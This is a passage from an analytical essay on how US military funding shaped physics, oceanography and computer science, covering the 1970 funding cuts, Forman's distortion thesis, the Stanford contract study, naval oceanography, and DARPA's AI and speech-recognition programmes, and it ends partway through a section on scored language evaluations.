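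Gross, Sampat and Zhang address this problem by comparing people and technologies that had depended on the Pentagon to different degrees. They compare early-career scientists whom the Defense Department was funding in 1970 with peers who went through the same inflation and the same slowdown in university hiring. If the defence-funded scientists fared worse afterwards, and the groups were otherwise alike, the loss of defence money is the most likely reason. For inventions, they compare areas of technology that were more and less exposed to the cuts.

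Gross and colleagues find that defence-funded scientists were more likely than their peers to leave universities, many of them for industry. After the cuts, the numbers of university scientists and PhDs fell across the United States, as did research output. Some of the scientists became more likely to patent, but overall the cuts appear to have reduced innovation linked to science in the related technologies, and the American lead shrank in fields that the Pentagon had once driven.

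The cuts also hurt the military. Fewer people with PhDs went to work in the defence industry. In the technology areas most exposed to the cuts, defence patents linked to science increased at first, then declined over a long period. One plausible explanation is that companies put the displaced scientists' accumulated knowledge to use, while universities trained fewer people to replace them. Because of the initial increase, someone evaluating the cuts in, say, 1975 might have judged them a success.

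The result for careers depends on how similar the Pentagon-funded scientists were to the peers they were compared with. The Pentagon was the most important funder of the physical sciences and engineering, and people in those fields could find jobs in industry more easily than most academics. Some might have left academia even without the cuts, so a convincing comparison needs peers from the same fields. The cuts also hurt the peers, because scientists who lost Pentagon money could compete with them for NSF grants. The difference between the groups therefore probably understates the total damage.

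The rise in patenting is weaker evidence that the moves were productive. In the 1970s companies patented routinely and universities rarely did, so a scientist who moved from a university to a company could have patented more even if they were no more inventive than before.

The cuts did a lot of harm even though total spending on university research held steady at a little over 0.2% of GDP between 1970 and 1975. Other funders must have replaced much of the Pentagon's money, but they had their own priorities, and a new grant in biology didn't help a solid-state physicist whose contract had ended.

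### Did the cuts correct an oversupply?

Some people in the profession thought the country had trained too many physicists. Gruner argued this by forecasting that universities would award about 6,500 doctorates in physics and astronomy from 1968 to 1973. He generously assumed that every new teaching post in college physics and every vacancy left by a death or retirement would go to a new PhD. That would provide about 3,700 jobs and leave up to 2,800 people to find new posts elsewhere. Employers outside teaching had created only 2,100 to 2,300 such posts in the previous five years, when federal research budgets were growing quickly.

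So physics was probably heading for a surplus of at least a few hundred people even if the boom had continued. By Gruner's figures, the halt in funding made the surplus much larger, and as many as 2,800 of the 6,500 graduates would have no post to go to if research employers stopped creating posts altogether.

Grodzins denied that physics had grown out of proportion. The number of physics doctorates awarded each year had risen by 9.5% a year over the previous dozen years, compared with 10.5% in the natural sciences as a whole and 8% in physics between 1920 and 1942. The growth was therefore not unusual, but it could not have continued indefinitely. At that rate, the number of new doctorates doubles in under eight years, and hiring would eventually have fallen behind.

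People also disagreed about how far the number of graduates should fall. Cartter proposed halving the number of PhDs produced in the 1970s. Koch replied that this advice suited fields like history and English, where most new PhDs became teachers and demand for them depended on student numbers. In physics, only about one in six did mainly teaching, and demand depended mostly on federal research money. Gruner feared that universities would overreact and cause another shortage by the late 1970s. The number of physics PhDs fell by almost as much as Cartter had recommended, but the shortage does not seem to have arrived, since Physics Today's 1980 article describes lean times throughout the decade. That counts in favour of those who thought a large reduction was necessary.

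The second half of the argument, that industry gained what universities lost, is less convincing. Companies had some reason to welcome a change. *Supply and Demand for Physicists* (Strassenburg, 1970) reported their complaints that new PhDs were too specialised and looked down on applied research. But industry's hiring of physicists halved between 1968 and 1970, according to Grodzins, so companies were least able to take on physicists when the need for jobs was greatest. Gross and colleagues' evidence suggests that the scientists who did move to industry brought some benefit, but not enough to make up for the lost research and training.

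A surplus of graduates is also a poor argument for cutting funding quickly. Universities could have admitted fewer students from 1965, when Cartter published his warning, and let the workforce adjust over several years. The sudden cut instead hurt people who had already finished their training.

### Who carried the loss

Experienced physicists had more trouble finding work than new graduates. By Grodzins's count, about 1,100 of the 1,500 new doctorates (73%) found an acceptable position in 1970, compared with 900 of roughly 1,500 experienced physicists (60%). New graduates were mobile and cheap to hire, and they usually had a professor and a department trying to find them a job.

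Most of the experienced physicists in trouble held insecure posts. About 2,000 were in postdoctoral positions, a quarter of which turned over each year. Others were untenured assistant and associate professors whose universities did not renew their appointments, or staff at national laboratories such as Brookhaven and Oak Ridge. In November 1970 the American Institute of Physics surveyed experienced physicists who had used its placement service that year. Only 60% of the 202 who replied were using their physics extensively. The sample is small and leaves out anyone who found work without the service, but the result is consistent with Gross and colleagues' finding that defence-funded scientists early in their careers were more likely to leave universities.

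Tenured professors kept their jobs more easily, although they lost grants and students. They also had reasons to keep training people for a shrinking job market. Grodzins noted that about 40% of the doctoral theses of 1970 were in nuclear or particle physics, neither of which had grown much for several years. About 1,500 people with doctorates worked in particle physics, and the field had more than 1,000 graduate students beyond their first year. At least three-quarters of those students would have to find work in another field. Universities had built new nuclear accelerators during the boom and would keep training students on them whether or not there were jobs for those students. By contrast, Koch found no apparent shortage of jobs in acoustics and optics, which were closer to practical applications.

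Space science also slumped after the Moon programme. *Funding Landscape of Early-Career Scientists* (2026) includes recollections from people who began their careers then. One scientist who received a PhD in 1972 wrote that "funding was almost nonexistent for myself and many colleagues". That scientist taught in a high school and worked as a laboratory technician before finding a low-paid postdoctoral post. Another, from the class of 1973, remembered that joining an active research group could put a young scientist on track for funding. These accounts probably make the period look better than it was, because people who left space science for good are unlikely to have answered.

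The radical magazine *Science for the People* objected to treating any of this as a series of bad career choices. Its December 1970 article *Unemployment of Scientists and Engineers* criticised Gruner for advising physicists to adjust to the situation without explaining its causes. This was a little unfair, since Gruner wrote at length about supply and demand. But the article was right that students took the risk. The government had encouraged them to enter science and could change its budget every year, while a student needed about five years to finish a doctorate and could not easily exchange it for another.

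Postdoctoral posts were one way departments kept people until the job market improved. A Physics Today article on the magazine's old job advertisements traces the profession's continuing reliance on these posts to the crisis of the 1970s.

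## Did defence money change what scientists studied?

The crash of 1970 showed how many American physicists owed their jobs to defence money. In the 1980s the historian Paul Forman argued that military patronage had also turned physicists away from the questions they would otherwise have pursued. Historians have disputed this "distortion thesis" ever since, partly because the word "distortion" implies both that military money changed physics and that it made physics worse.

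### Forman and his critics

Forman set out the thesis in *Behind Quantum Electronics*, the 1987 article that also measured the defence agencies' share of physics funding.

1. Defence agencies paid for almost all academic physics, so physicists had few other sources of money.
2. The agencies wanted techniques and devices more than they wanted new theories.
3. Physicists therefore moved into work that served those needs, above all in solid-state physics and in quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser.
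4. Without that pressure, they would have spent more of their effort on fundamental questions.
5. Most of them did not notice the change, because they still regarded their own research as disinterested.

The claim that physicists did not notice answers the objection that they remembered choosing their own problems. It also makes the thesis harder to test, because their memories become weak evidence.

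Later historians have found good examples of military needs creating new areas of research. One is nonlinear optics, the study of light so intense that it changes how a material responds to it. According to Physics Today, Benjamin Wilson argued in 2015 that the field grew out of hopes in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers. Its founders moved easily between secret research for government contractors and open research at elite universities.

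Kevles replied to Forman in 1990 that there was no undistorted physics. He argued that physics in any period is what physicists do with the support they have, so the physics of 1935 is no purer a standard than that of 1955. Kevles also found that physics became more diverse under defence patronage. Particle physics, which had little obvious military use, flourished along with microelectronics. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for factory-sized accelerators, and according to a lecture by Kaiser, physicists were discovering new particles often enough by the early 1950s that people joked about it.

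Kevles's objection that there is no true physics to distort works better against the word "distortion" than against the claim that the Pentagon changed which problems physicists chose. His own conclusion that physics became part of the national security system across a broad front suggests that it did.

Bromberg (2006), in *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America*, examined the papers of physicists in quantum electronics and quantum optics, the fields that supporters of the thesis cite most. She found that physicists working on military devices were pursuing foundational questions at the same time. Her main case is Marlan Scully, a laser physicist whose applied and basic research informed each other. He later helped devise the "quantum eraser", an experiment that tests whether erasing the record of a particle's path can restore an interference pattern.

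Bromberg's evidence shows that device work did not stop physicists from thinking about foundations, but it is weaker on the field as a whole. Scully began his career in the 1960s, while Forman's article covers 1940 to 1960. And if every physicist had cut foundational work from half their time to a tenth, their papers would still contain both kinds of research.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as fundamental. Weisel (2008), in *Properties and Phenomena*, distinguishes two ideas of basic physics. Cosmologists and particle physicists look for the origin of the universe and the ultimate constituents of matter. In solid-state and plasma physics, basic research means finding out how a kind of matter behaves, often using laws physicists already know. Someone looking for ultimate laws will see much of laser physics as a diversion, while a solid-state physicist may see a series of discoveries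 in the same work.

Weisel's subject, plasma physics, is a rough test of how funding for applied work affects a field. Plasmas are ionised gases, and the American government hoped to generate power by fusing atomic nuclei in very hot ones. Fusion research was a national priority from 1951 to 1958 and again from about 1970 to 1982. During the first period, researchers who wanted a working reactor made basic discoveries. The plasmas in their machines kept becoming unstable, and in 1955 a Princeton group presented a general way to predict this. Calculating how a disturbed plasma would move was often impossible, so the group calculated whether a small disturbance would lower the plasma's energy. If it did, the disturbance would grow.

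Roger Geiger, a historian of universities, thinks Forman exaggerated the harm, because patrons and scientists mostly wanted the same things until the late 1960s. Weisel partly agrees, but he also finds that the 1970s boom in fusion research weakened the study of plasmas in space and industry and narrowed the field's idea of basic research. Applied money produced fundamental results but also influenced which results physicists looked for. Much of this money was for energy rather than weapons, so the case is evidence about mission agencies in general.

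### Compared with what?

To settle whether defence money distorted physics, Forman's supporters and critics would have to show whether physicists with the same money but fewer obligations would have chosen substantially different problems. Nobody can observe what those physicists would have done, and the two sides often have different alternatives in mind. The numbers below are invented.

| | Fundamental projects | Device projects | Total |
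|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| After the war, with defence money | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| After the war, without it | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| After the war, same sum from a civilian agency | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

In this example, the fundamental share of physics falls from 60% to 30% with defence money, but the number of fundamental projects grows fivefold. That is more than three times as many as there would have been without the money, but half as many as if a civilian agency had spent the same amount. Historians have records only for the first two rows, so they can agree on all the recorded facts and still disagree about whether defence money distorted physics.

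Without defence money, physicists in the early 1950s would probably have had much less funding, because the NSF was still tiny and Congress showed no sign of wanting to fund civilian physics on the Pentagon's scale. This favours Kevles and Geiger. By the mid-1960s, Congress was spending heavily on civilian science, so a civilian agency could more plausibly have taken over the Pentagon's role.

The available substitutes for a proper comparison all have problems. Pre-war physics was much smaller and had its own patrons, and Britain and the Soviet Union also had military programmes. Comparing physicists with Navy contracts to those with NSF grants wouldn't settle the matter, because physicists who were already interested in devices were more likely to apply to the Navy.

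### The Stanford contracts

Some people who worked near defence money believed that the Pentagon was hardly selective about the projects it funded. The linguist Noam Chomsky, who spent most of his career at MIT, said in a 2016 conversation quoted by the website Science and Revolution that "the military didn't care what you were doing". He saw the Pentagon as a convenient way to use taxes to build high-tech industry.

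Glantz and Albers (1974), in *Department of Defense R & D in the University*, reached the opposite conclusion. Their study came out of courses that Stanford students started during the Vietnam War protests. With several colleagues, they examined every Defense Department contract active at the university on 9 February 1971. Of the 111 contracts, 96 were for research, worth $12.6 million, and 15 were for development, worth $1.5 million. They compared the researchers' descriptions of each project with the short one a Pentagon official had filed in a military database, and invited the researchers to comment.

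Officials and professors often described the same work very differently. The officials gave it a military purpose, which the professors mostly left out of their proposals. One project concerned semiconductors whose atoms are not arranged in a regular crystal. The Army's description linked it to materials for night-vision devices. The physicist in charge, William Spicer, objected that "absolutely no connection" could be made between the two. The official who had written the description stood by it. The chief scientist of the Army Research Office said he could see why Spicer disagreed, but that basic research, like beauty, is "in the eye of the beholder".

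Glantz and Albers then traced how the services decided what research to fund. Planners started with a soldier's task, such as communicating with a commander. From that they derived a piece of equipment, then a technology it would need, such as very low-power circuits, and finally a list of research objectives. A proposal was funded only if it passed two reviews. Outside scientists judged its merit, and scientists in a military laboratory judged whether it would help their work.

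The Pentagon received between four and ten times as many proposals as it could fund, so it could shape research by choosing among them, without giving orders. Suppose an agency receives 100 proposals, 30 of them relevant to its needs, and can afford 20. It can fund only relevant projects without asking anyone to change a proposal, and all 20 researchers can truthfully say that the idea was theirs. Researchers who are turned down have a reason to pick a more relevant topic next time.

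The need for military relevance did not always interfere with the science. The Navy supported a superconducting electron accelerator at Stanford, although most of the physics done with it had no apparent military use. The Navy wanted to learn how to build large refrigerators that run at extremely low temperatures, because they might improve radar on ships. Since its interest was in the equipment, the physicists could study what they liked with the beam.

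Parts of the study probably make military control look tighter than it was. The officials wrote their descriptions while Congress was pressing the Pentagon to prove that its research was relevant. The Pentagon pointed out that it had never asked professors to discuss military uses in their proposals, so the officials' descriptions and the professors' were bound to differ. Glantz and Albers matched all but six of the contracts to official military research objectives, but most engineering projects would have fitted at least one objective. The Air Force and Navy arranged their objectives by scientific discipline, and the Army's 51 themes included some as broad as "Ceramics for Structural Use".

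The study also covers only one university, with a strong engineering school, on one day. Its largest gap is the lack of rejected proposals, which could have shown what the Pentagon chose not to fund. Still, the evidence of the two-part review does not depend on how anyone worded a database entry, and it contradicts Chomsky's claim that the military didn't care. Three Pentagon officials told the Stanford group that without their department's interest, laser physics at Stanford would have had less support, and that the NSF would probably have spent the money on different kinds of projects. They had an incentive to exaggerate their influence, but historians usually have no such comparison with what would have happened without military interest, and the judgment of the officials who made the grants supports Forman.

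### What the Navy wanted to know about the ocean

Oceanography has a longer history of dependence on one patron. Before the Second World War, the field was small and poorly funded in the United States, and mostly limited to coastal waters. The Navy then needed to know about the deep sea, where submarines operated, and paid for most American research on it for decades. Oreskes argues in *Science on a Mission* (2021) that this money created both important knowledge and lasting areas of ignorance.

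Navy funding led to large gains in oceanography. Sonar operators had trouble with the thermocline, a layer where the water cools rapidly with depth and changes the path of sound, so the Navy paid oceanographers to explain it. They found that differences in density, together with the Earth's rotation, drive deep currents that carry cold water towards the tropics and help maintain the layer. In Oreskes's account, as described in Watkins and Ohnesorge's (2023) review of her book, the Navy drew attention to a part of the ocean that almost everyone else had ignored. A military problem led to a better fundamental question, the reverse of what Forman's thesis would suggest.

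Life in the ocean received much less attention. In 1965 the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed looking for giant squid with *Alvin*, a Navy-funded deep-sea submersible. The search did not take place, and nobody photographed a live giant squid in the deep sea until 2004, according to Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*. The neglect of how underwater sound affects animals was more serious, since the Navy was making much of the noise.

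That omission caused problems for oceanographers when naval funding shrank at the end of the Cold War. Some of them proposed to measure ocean warming by sending pulses of sound over long distances, because sound travels faster in warmer water. Marine biologists and members of the public feared that the noise would harm whales and other mammals. Issues in Science and Technology's *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage* describes how the protests surprised the oceanographers, who had little evidence to answer them with. For decades they had dealt little with marine biologists. Oreskes also thinks that naval priorities made most oceanographers slow to take up climate change.

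Briscoe (2021), an oceanographer who later managed research programmes for the Navy, rejects most of this in a review of the book. He worked at Woods Hole, one of the main oceanographic institutions, near two of the scientists who had worried about naval influence, and says the military never told either of them what to do. By his account, the Office of Naval Research looked for the best people and let them follow their interests. He adds that no agency can fund everything, so a decision not to fund research on giant squid proves little. Briscoe also accuses Oreskes of confusing the effects of secrecy with the effects of funding. This is a fair criticism of one of her best-known claims, that the Navy delayed the theory of plate tectonics by keeping maps of the sea floor secret, because a funder could stop keeping data secret without changing what research it funds.

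Briscoe remembers that in the early 1970s he and his colleagues would win a naval grant and later come across a document in which officials had made up the "military relevance" of their work. By contrast, the Army official told Glantz and Albers that such statements put into writing the principles on which the Army had always chosen projects. Both accounts may be true, since the Office of Naval Research had a reputation for giving scientists more freedom. But Briscoe also had his independence to defend, and the official had his agency's usefulness to the military.

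Briscoe observes that nobody gave orders, but Oreskes's argument doesn't require that anyone did. If an agency funds talented physical oceanographers and geophysicists but few marine biologists, they can all work freely and still produce a great deal of research on currents and hardly any on whales. In 1959 the director of Woods Hole told the NSF that naval support for physical oceanography had been unrestrictive, but that the dependence of research programmes on military projects had "invariably influenced to some degree" their direction. Briscoe replies that the director was asking the NSF for money and shaped his letter to suit. That is a good reason to discount the letter, though the director's concession that naval support was unrestrictive is more believable because it didn't help his case.

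Scientists' own accounts can be unreliable, as those of the submersible *Alvin* show. Oreskes found that popular histories credited *Alvin* to scientific curiosity, although the Navy had built it for underwater warfare and salvage and used it for such work for its first three years. Oceanographers used to joke about painting their projects blue, which meant inventing a naval purpose to get money. Oreskes argues that they more often painted them white afterwards, by leaving the naval purpose out. Briscoe's simpler explanation is that the writers were describing the scientific dives and had no reason to list the others.

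If scientists' denials of influence count as evidence of it, no testimony could refute Oreskes's thesis that defence money changed what they studied. Her case is therefore strongest where it relies on dates, budgets and missing research, as it does with the neglect of marine life. But even that neglect has to be compared with what would have happened without the Navy, since there might then have been very little American deep-sea research of any kind.

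### Crowded courses in quantum mechanics

Defence money could also have changed physics by increasing the number of students, without anyone selecting research topics. In "Training Quantum Mechanics", part of his 2020 course *Physics in the 20th Century*, Kaiser argues that the enrolment boom produced physicists who were skilled at calculating with quantum theory but seldom asked what it meant.

Quantum theory predicts the results of experiments extremely well, but physicists have never agreed about what it implies for the world between measurements, a question its European founders argued about at length. Kaiser compared lecture notes from American graduate courses of different sizes, and textbooks from before, during and after the boom. Professors were more likely to spend time on interpretation in small classes, while in large ones they concentrated on methods of calculation, as did the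 textbooks of the boom years. The practical reason is that a professor with a hundred students can mark calculations much faster than essays.

The comparison between small and large courses is the most useful part of this evidence. All American physicists lived through the same Cold War, so a general preference for practical work cannot easily explain the difference. But course size was not random. Large departments may have attracted more students who wanted technical careers, and professors who enjoyed philosophical questions may have preferred smaller ones.

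If crowding was the cause, interpretation should have returned when enrolment collapsed in the 1970s. It did to some extent, but physicists also had a new reason to be interested. In 1964 John Bell had shown how experiments could test some of the old philosophical questions, and the first such tests took place in the early 1970s. The timing therefore fits Kaiser's explanation but doesn't confirm it.

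Even if Kaiser is right, the process he describes differs from the one Forman described, because it didn't require Pentagon officials to have any view on quantum philosophy. A civilian agency that paid for equally rapid growth would presumably have crowded classrooms just as much, so this change came more from the speed of expansion than from the military source of the money.

### How much money does it take to move a scientist?

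Economists have recently tried to measure how funding changes what scientists study, which historians could only infer. Most of their evidence comes from health research, but a few studies deal with energy. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared scientists who won grants from the Department of Energy or the NSF with similar scientists who did not. After the award, the winners' publications moved closer to the topic of the grant. The change was largest for ARPA-E, an energy agency modelled on DARPA that aims to attract people from other fields, and smaller for the NSF's general calls. Scientists who applied to ARPA-E may already have been planning to change topics, and matching them to others with similar records cannot fully rule that out.

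Getting an established scientist to change topics appears to be expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied how biomedical researchers responded when the National Institutes of Health offered grants on specified topics. He found that it took a substantial amount of expected funding (the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it) to make a scientist change direction even slightly. Targeted grants may still be good value, because they attracted more productive scientists.

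That result makes a simple version of the distortion thesis less plausible, since physicists in the 1950s presumably also had skills and equipment they were reluctant to abandon. But Myers studied a much less extreme situation than Forman did. Scientists can be hard to redirect when one agency among several offers a special grant, and easier to redirect when nearly all the money comes with similar conditions.

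Students have less work to abandon than established scientists if they change topics. *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?* (Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues, 2025) estimates how Department of Energy budgets affect the number of doctoral dissertations on particular technologies, such as solar power or nuclear fission. Promising technologies attract both money and students, so simply comparing budgets with dissertation counts would be misleading. The researchers therefore use the difference between what the department requests for a technology and what Congress provides. Congress sometimes adds money for reasons unrelated to scientific promise, as when an influential senator has a national laboratory in his state. The researchers predict each appropriation from the department's request, the year, the technology and the parties in power, and treat the part they can't predict as close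 to random.

In preliminary results, a 10% increase in accumulated funding is associated with about 2% to 4% more dissertations, an elasticity of 0.2 to 0.4. Older money counts for less in the accumulated total.

| Change in accumulated funding | Change in dissertations at 0.2 | Change in dissertations at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% rise | 2% more | 4% more |
| Doubling | 15% more | 32% more |
| Halving | 13% fewer | 24% fewer |

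Each additional dissertation costs $3 million to $6 million, far more than a student's stipend, because the same appropriations also pay for equipment, senior researchers and work outside universities.

These estimates are fragile. The predictions account for 92% to 96% of the variation in appropriations, so the estimates depend on the remaining 4% to 8%, and Dugoua and colleagues themselves raise the problem of a weak instrument. They also identify energy dissertations by searching titles and abstracts for certain terms. When they checked this method against official patent categories, it identified only 36% of the energy patents, and 38% of the patents it identified were not in the energy categories. A student who added the word "hydrogen" to an abstract to please a sponsor, without changing the research, could count as a new energy researcher.

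The count of dissertations also combines two effects. An extra thesis on solar cells may come from someone who would otherwise have studied a different material, or from someone who would not have done a doctorate at all. Only the first is a diversion in Forman's sense. *Funding the U.S. Scientific Training Ecosystem* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that each additional government-funded doctoral student leads to roughly one additional PhD. If so, the money mainly adds scientists rather than drawing them from other subjects.

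None of these economists has studied growth on the scale of academic physics, where basic research funding rose 25-fold in fifteen years. At an elasticity of 0.2 to 0.4, that increase alone would multiply the number of dissertations by about two to four. This calculation extrapolates the energy estimates far beyond the funding changes they were based on. But it suggests that defence agencies could have staffed new fields such as quantum electronics largely with new physicists, while most older physicists continued with the work they already knew.

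## What did defence funding do to computer science and AI?

Unlike physics, which was long established when the Pentagon began to fund it, computer science was hardly a discipline when ARPA opened an office to fund it in 1962. Few people had settled research programmes for the funding to redirect. Over the following decades, ARPA funded AI on terms that varied widely, from loose grants to military milestones and scored competitions. This makes the effects of funding terms easier to see in AI than in physics, although the technology and the size of the field were also changing.

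### Loose money for a few universities

The first funding for AI was small and mostly private. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched the field. A year later, a military-funded laboratory gave John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two assistant professors at MIT, a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine to start an AI project.

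The budget of ARPA's new Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) grew from $9 million in 1962 to $23 million in 1970. Its first director, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, wanted people to work with computers interactively, at a time when most users submitted a job and waited for the result. The Pentagon wanted better command and control, the systems through which commanders follow events and give orders. Licklider thought the two goals posed the same problem. In archival interviews that Russell collected, Licklider recalled that his superiors agreed.

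IPTO's managers, usually academics serving for two years, picked projects themselves without peer review and had to convince only the head of the office and the head of ARPA. They preferred teams to individuals and signed contracts for several years, so graduate students could count on support until they finished their PhDs. Allan Blue, an IPTO administrator, recalled "no concern with relevance". MIT's Project MAC received $25 million between 1963 and 1970 and spent roughly a third of its annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

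IPTO funded Project MAC, which advanced time-sharing, in which a computer switches between many users so quickly that each seems to have it to themselves. By the mid-1970s, almost every mainframe on sale could do this. IPTO also paid for much of the early work on computer graphics and for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, said that nothing like ARPA's support "had been in our wildest imaginings".

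Newell worked at Carnegie Mellon, which with MIT, Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) received most of the AI money. The National Research Council lists nine universities in a second tier, including Illinois, Texas and Maryland. ARPA could concentrate its funds because it had a military mission and no duty to spread money across the country. The NSF had to consider geography, and it supported individual researchers at many more universities. But in 1967 its computing office spent $11.3 million of its $12.8 million on institutional computing services. ARPA's centres also trained far more people than they could employ. The National Research Council thinks this made the ideas spread faster, because graduates took the new methods to other universities and companies, even though they could not expect the same support there.

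ARPA's funding gave it power over the people it supported. When Robert Taylor, then head of IPTO, wanted Lawrence Roberts to build the ARPANET, he had ARPA's director telephone Roberts's laboratory, which got 51% of its money from the Pentagon. Taylor later called this blackmail. Roberts in turn told universities that they would get no new computers until they had used up the capacity available on the network. McCarthy and Minsky resisted sharing their machines, though according to Roberts they came to value the connection. Most accounts of IPTO giving researchers a free hand come from people who gave out its money or received it, and applicants it rejected might remember it differently.

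### The speech programme

Funding terms became stricter from 1969, when Roberts took over IPTO and set up a formal AI programme with its own budget line. The Mansfield Amendment, which required research to have a direct military purpose, became law the same year. Money for the big three universities hardly fell, but officials now asked for interim reports and tangible results. IPTO had classed all its computing work as basic research, but by the early 1970s more than half its budget was for "exploratory development".

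Some of this change was only on paper, since some managers expected to do little more than rewrite project descriptions. But it had a real effect on SRI, which had invested heavily in robotics. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a scathing report on AI for the British research council, an American panel raised some of the same questions, and DARPA (as ARPA was called from 1972) moved money out of robotics.

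The clearest example of the new style is the Speech Understanding Research programme, which Roberts began in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a computer that could understand anyone speaking continuously with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, reduced the goal to 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken by a limited number of people in a quiet room. They also wanted the computer to misunderstand fewer than 10% of utterances. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to continue for another five.

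ARPA's programme attracted researchers who were not yet part of it, without needing to order them to join. Stanford University's *A Proposal for Speech Understanding Research* (1973) offered to tie a speech project already under way more closely to ARPA's effort.

After five years, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems, Harpy and Hearsay, and the company Bolt, Beranek and Newman demonstrated another. A fourth, from SRI and the System Development Corporation, never reached the tests. Harpy came closest to the targets and may have beaten them. But DARPA and the researchers had not settled the details of the test in 1971, so they argued over whether Harpy had passed. Some DARPA managers decided the programme had failed, and the agency cancelled the second five years.

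A better test might not have saved the project. Licklider believed it had met its main objectives and had lost its funding because it had no "conspicuously good demonstrable device" to show. If he was right, meeting the written target mattered less than impressing a visiting official. But Licklider had helped set the target, so he had a stake in saying the researchers had reached it.

James Baker, a graduate student on the programme at Carnegie Mellon, developed the approach that eventually succeeded, which treated speech as a statistical problem. His program, Dragon, used hidden Markov models, which assume that a sequence of unseen states (such as the parts of words) produces the sounds, each with a certain probability. The computer looks for the word sequence most likely to have produced the recording. Most researchers at Carnegie Mellon wanted instead to give computers knowledge of grammar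 and meaning. Baker and his wife Janet, who worked on Dragon with him, moved to IBM in 1975 and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. In 1997 the company released dictation software with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

DARPA's targets left room for Baker's method because they specified what a system must do, but not how. The deadline was the larger problem. The commercial product arrived 26 years after the programme began, and IBM and later DARPA contracts helped sustain the research in the meantime.

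### Chips on open terms, and on closed ones

Not every programme after 1970 had a stated military goal. In 1978 DARPA began to fund university work on very large scale integrated circuits, which are chips with very many components. It let researchers publish freely, classified none of the results and accepted projects with only an indirect connection to defence. The programme's annual budget passed $93 million in 1982. The programme supported the research behind Sun's workstations and a simpler, faster type of processor that several companies soon sold. It also paid for a service that made small batches of experimental chips. Researchers at more than 360 institutions had used the service by 1989.

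The Pentagon's other big chip programme, which began in 1980, required direct military relevance and restricted publication. It cost more than $900 million over the decade, and few of its chips reached military equipment. The comparison favours open terms, but it isn't quite fair, because this programme was meant to get commercial technology into weapons, and the military's slow purchasing procedures would have obstructed that even without restrictions on publication.

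### Strategic Computing and the Japanese threat

In 1981 Japan announced a "Fifth Generation" project to build computers suited to AI. Japanese companies had just taken over much of the markets for cars and memory chips, and many Americans feared that computers would be next. Robert Kahn, who now ran IPTO, and DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, told Congress that national security depended on a strong domestic computer industry. Congress agreed to fund their Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993.

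The National Research Council gives the planned cost as $600 million in one chapter and $1 billion over ten years in another. The smaller sum was probably for the first five years. Kahn wanted AI programs to run a thousand times faster, and he planned three applications to interest the armed services:

- an unmanned land vehicle for the Army that could cross hostile terrain using visual sensors
- a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force that would respond to a fighter pilot's spoken commands
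- a battle management system for the Navy, to advise commanders at sea

The plan scheduled breakthroughs in advance. It also shifted money towards companies, which received between nearly half and 60% of the total. More than 20 of the 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence firms.

The National Research Council's figures for all federal spending on AI research show how the mix changed.

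| Millions of dollars | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 44 | 86 |
| Applied research outside Strategic Computing | 13 | 73 |
| Strategic Computing (all counted as applied) | 49 | 115 |
| Total | 106 | 274 |
| Applied share | 58% | 69% |

The budget for basic research nearly doubled, but its share of the total fell, as may also have happened to fundamental physics in the 1950s. The initiative was not the only reason for the shift, because applied work outside it grew even faster. Other agencies also took on more of the basic research, which reduced the Defense Department's share of it from 73% to 59%. The division between basic and applied research is rough, since officials could classify a project to suit the politics of the year.

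Contractors had trouble meeting the best-known milestones, either because the AI did not work well enough or because they could not fit it into larger systems. The land vehicle did achieve some of its navigation goals, and later driverless-car projects built on that work. The funding also produced DART, a planning program that the military used to move troops and supplies in the 1991 Gulf War. A former head of ARPA reportedly said that DART alone had justified everything the agency ever spent on AI. A former head is not a neutral judge, and supporting the claim would require an estimate of what the same planning would have cost without DART.

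The planners did not get the general machine intelligence they had hoped for. Jack Schwartz, who took over IPTO in 1987, cut AI funding severely, and DARPA's interest in fast computers shifted towards problems such as weather modelling. The firms that sold expensive computers designed for Lisp, the main AI programming language, also lost their customers to cheaper general-purpose workstations, and their industry collapsed. Sun, whose workstations hurt these firms most, had grown out of DARPA's chip programme.

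Some computer scientists had objected to Strategic Computing from the start. *New Generation computing* (Newman, 1983), a message sent to an online AI discussion group that December, set quotations from Kahn beside quotations from a leader of the Japanese project to show that the two countries were pursuing different things, since the Japanese said they hoped to solve human and social problems. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, co-founded by Severo Ornstein, an engineer who had helped to build the ARPANET, also argued against military AI. In a 1984 critique of the initiative, Ornstein and two colleagues argued that AI could not be trusted in battle, where the unexpected happens constantly, and that promising otherwise would give politicians a false sense of security. The group's essays later appeared as *Computers in Battle: Will They Work?* Kita (2018), in a Japanese-language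 history of the group, notes that the book has a reputation for helping to turn opinion against President Reagan's missile-defence plan, a separate programme that the public often confused with Strategic Computing.

Other researchers complained, on more professional grounds, that demonstrations were displacing ideas, and some called the 1980s "years of distraction". The missed milestones support the critics who doubted the technology. The budget figures give less support to the claim of distraction, because basic AI research had more money in 1988 than in 1984. Still, a professor who spent those years preparing a demonstration for the Army could have been distracted, whatever the national totals were.

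### How scoring changed language research

When DARPA returned to speech recognition in 1984, managers and researchers agreed on the tests beforehand to avoid another quarrel like the one over Harpy. DARPA and the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) ran yearly evaluations in which all participants worked on the same material. Groups without DARPA contracts also took part, including teams from AT&T, Cambridge and France.

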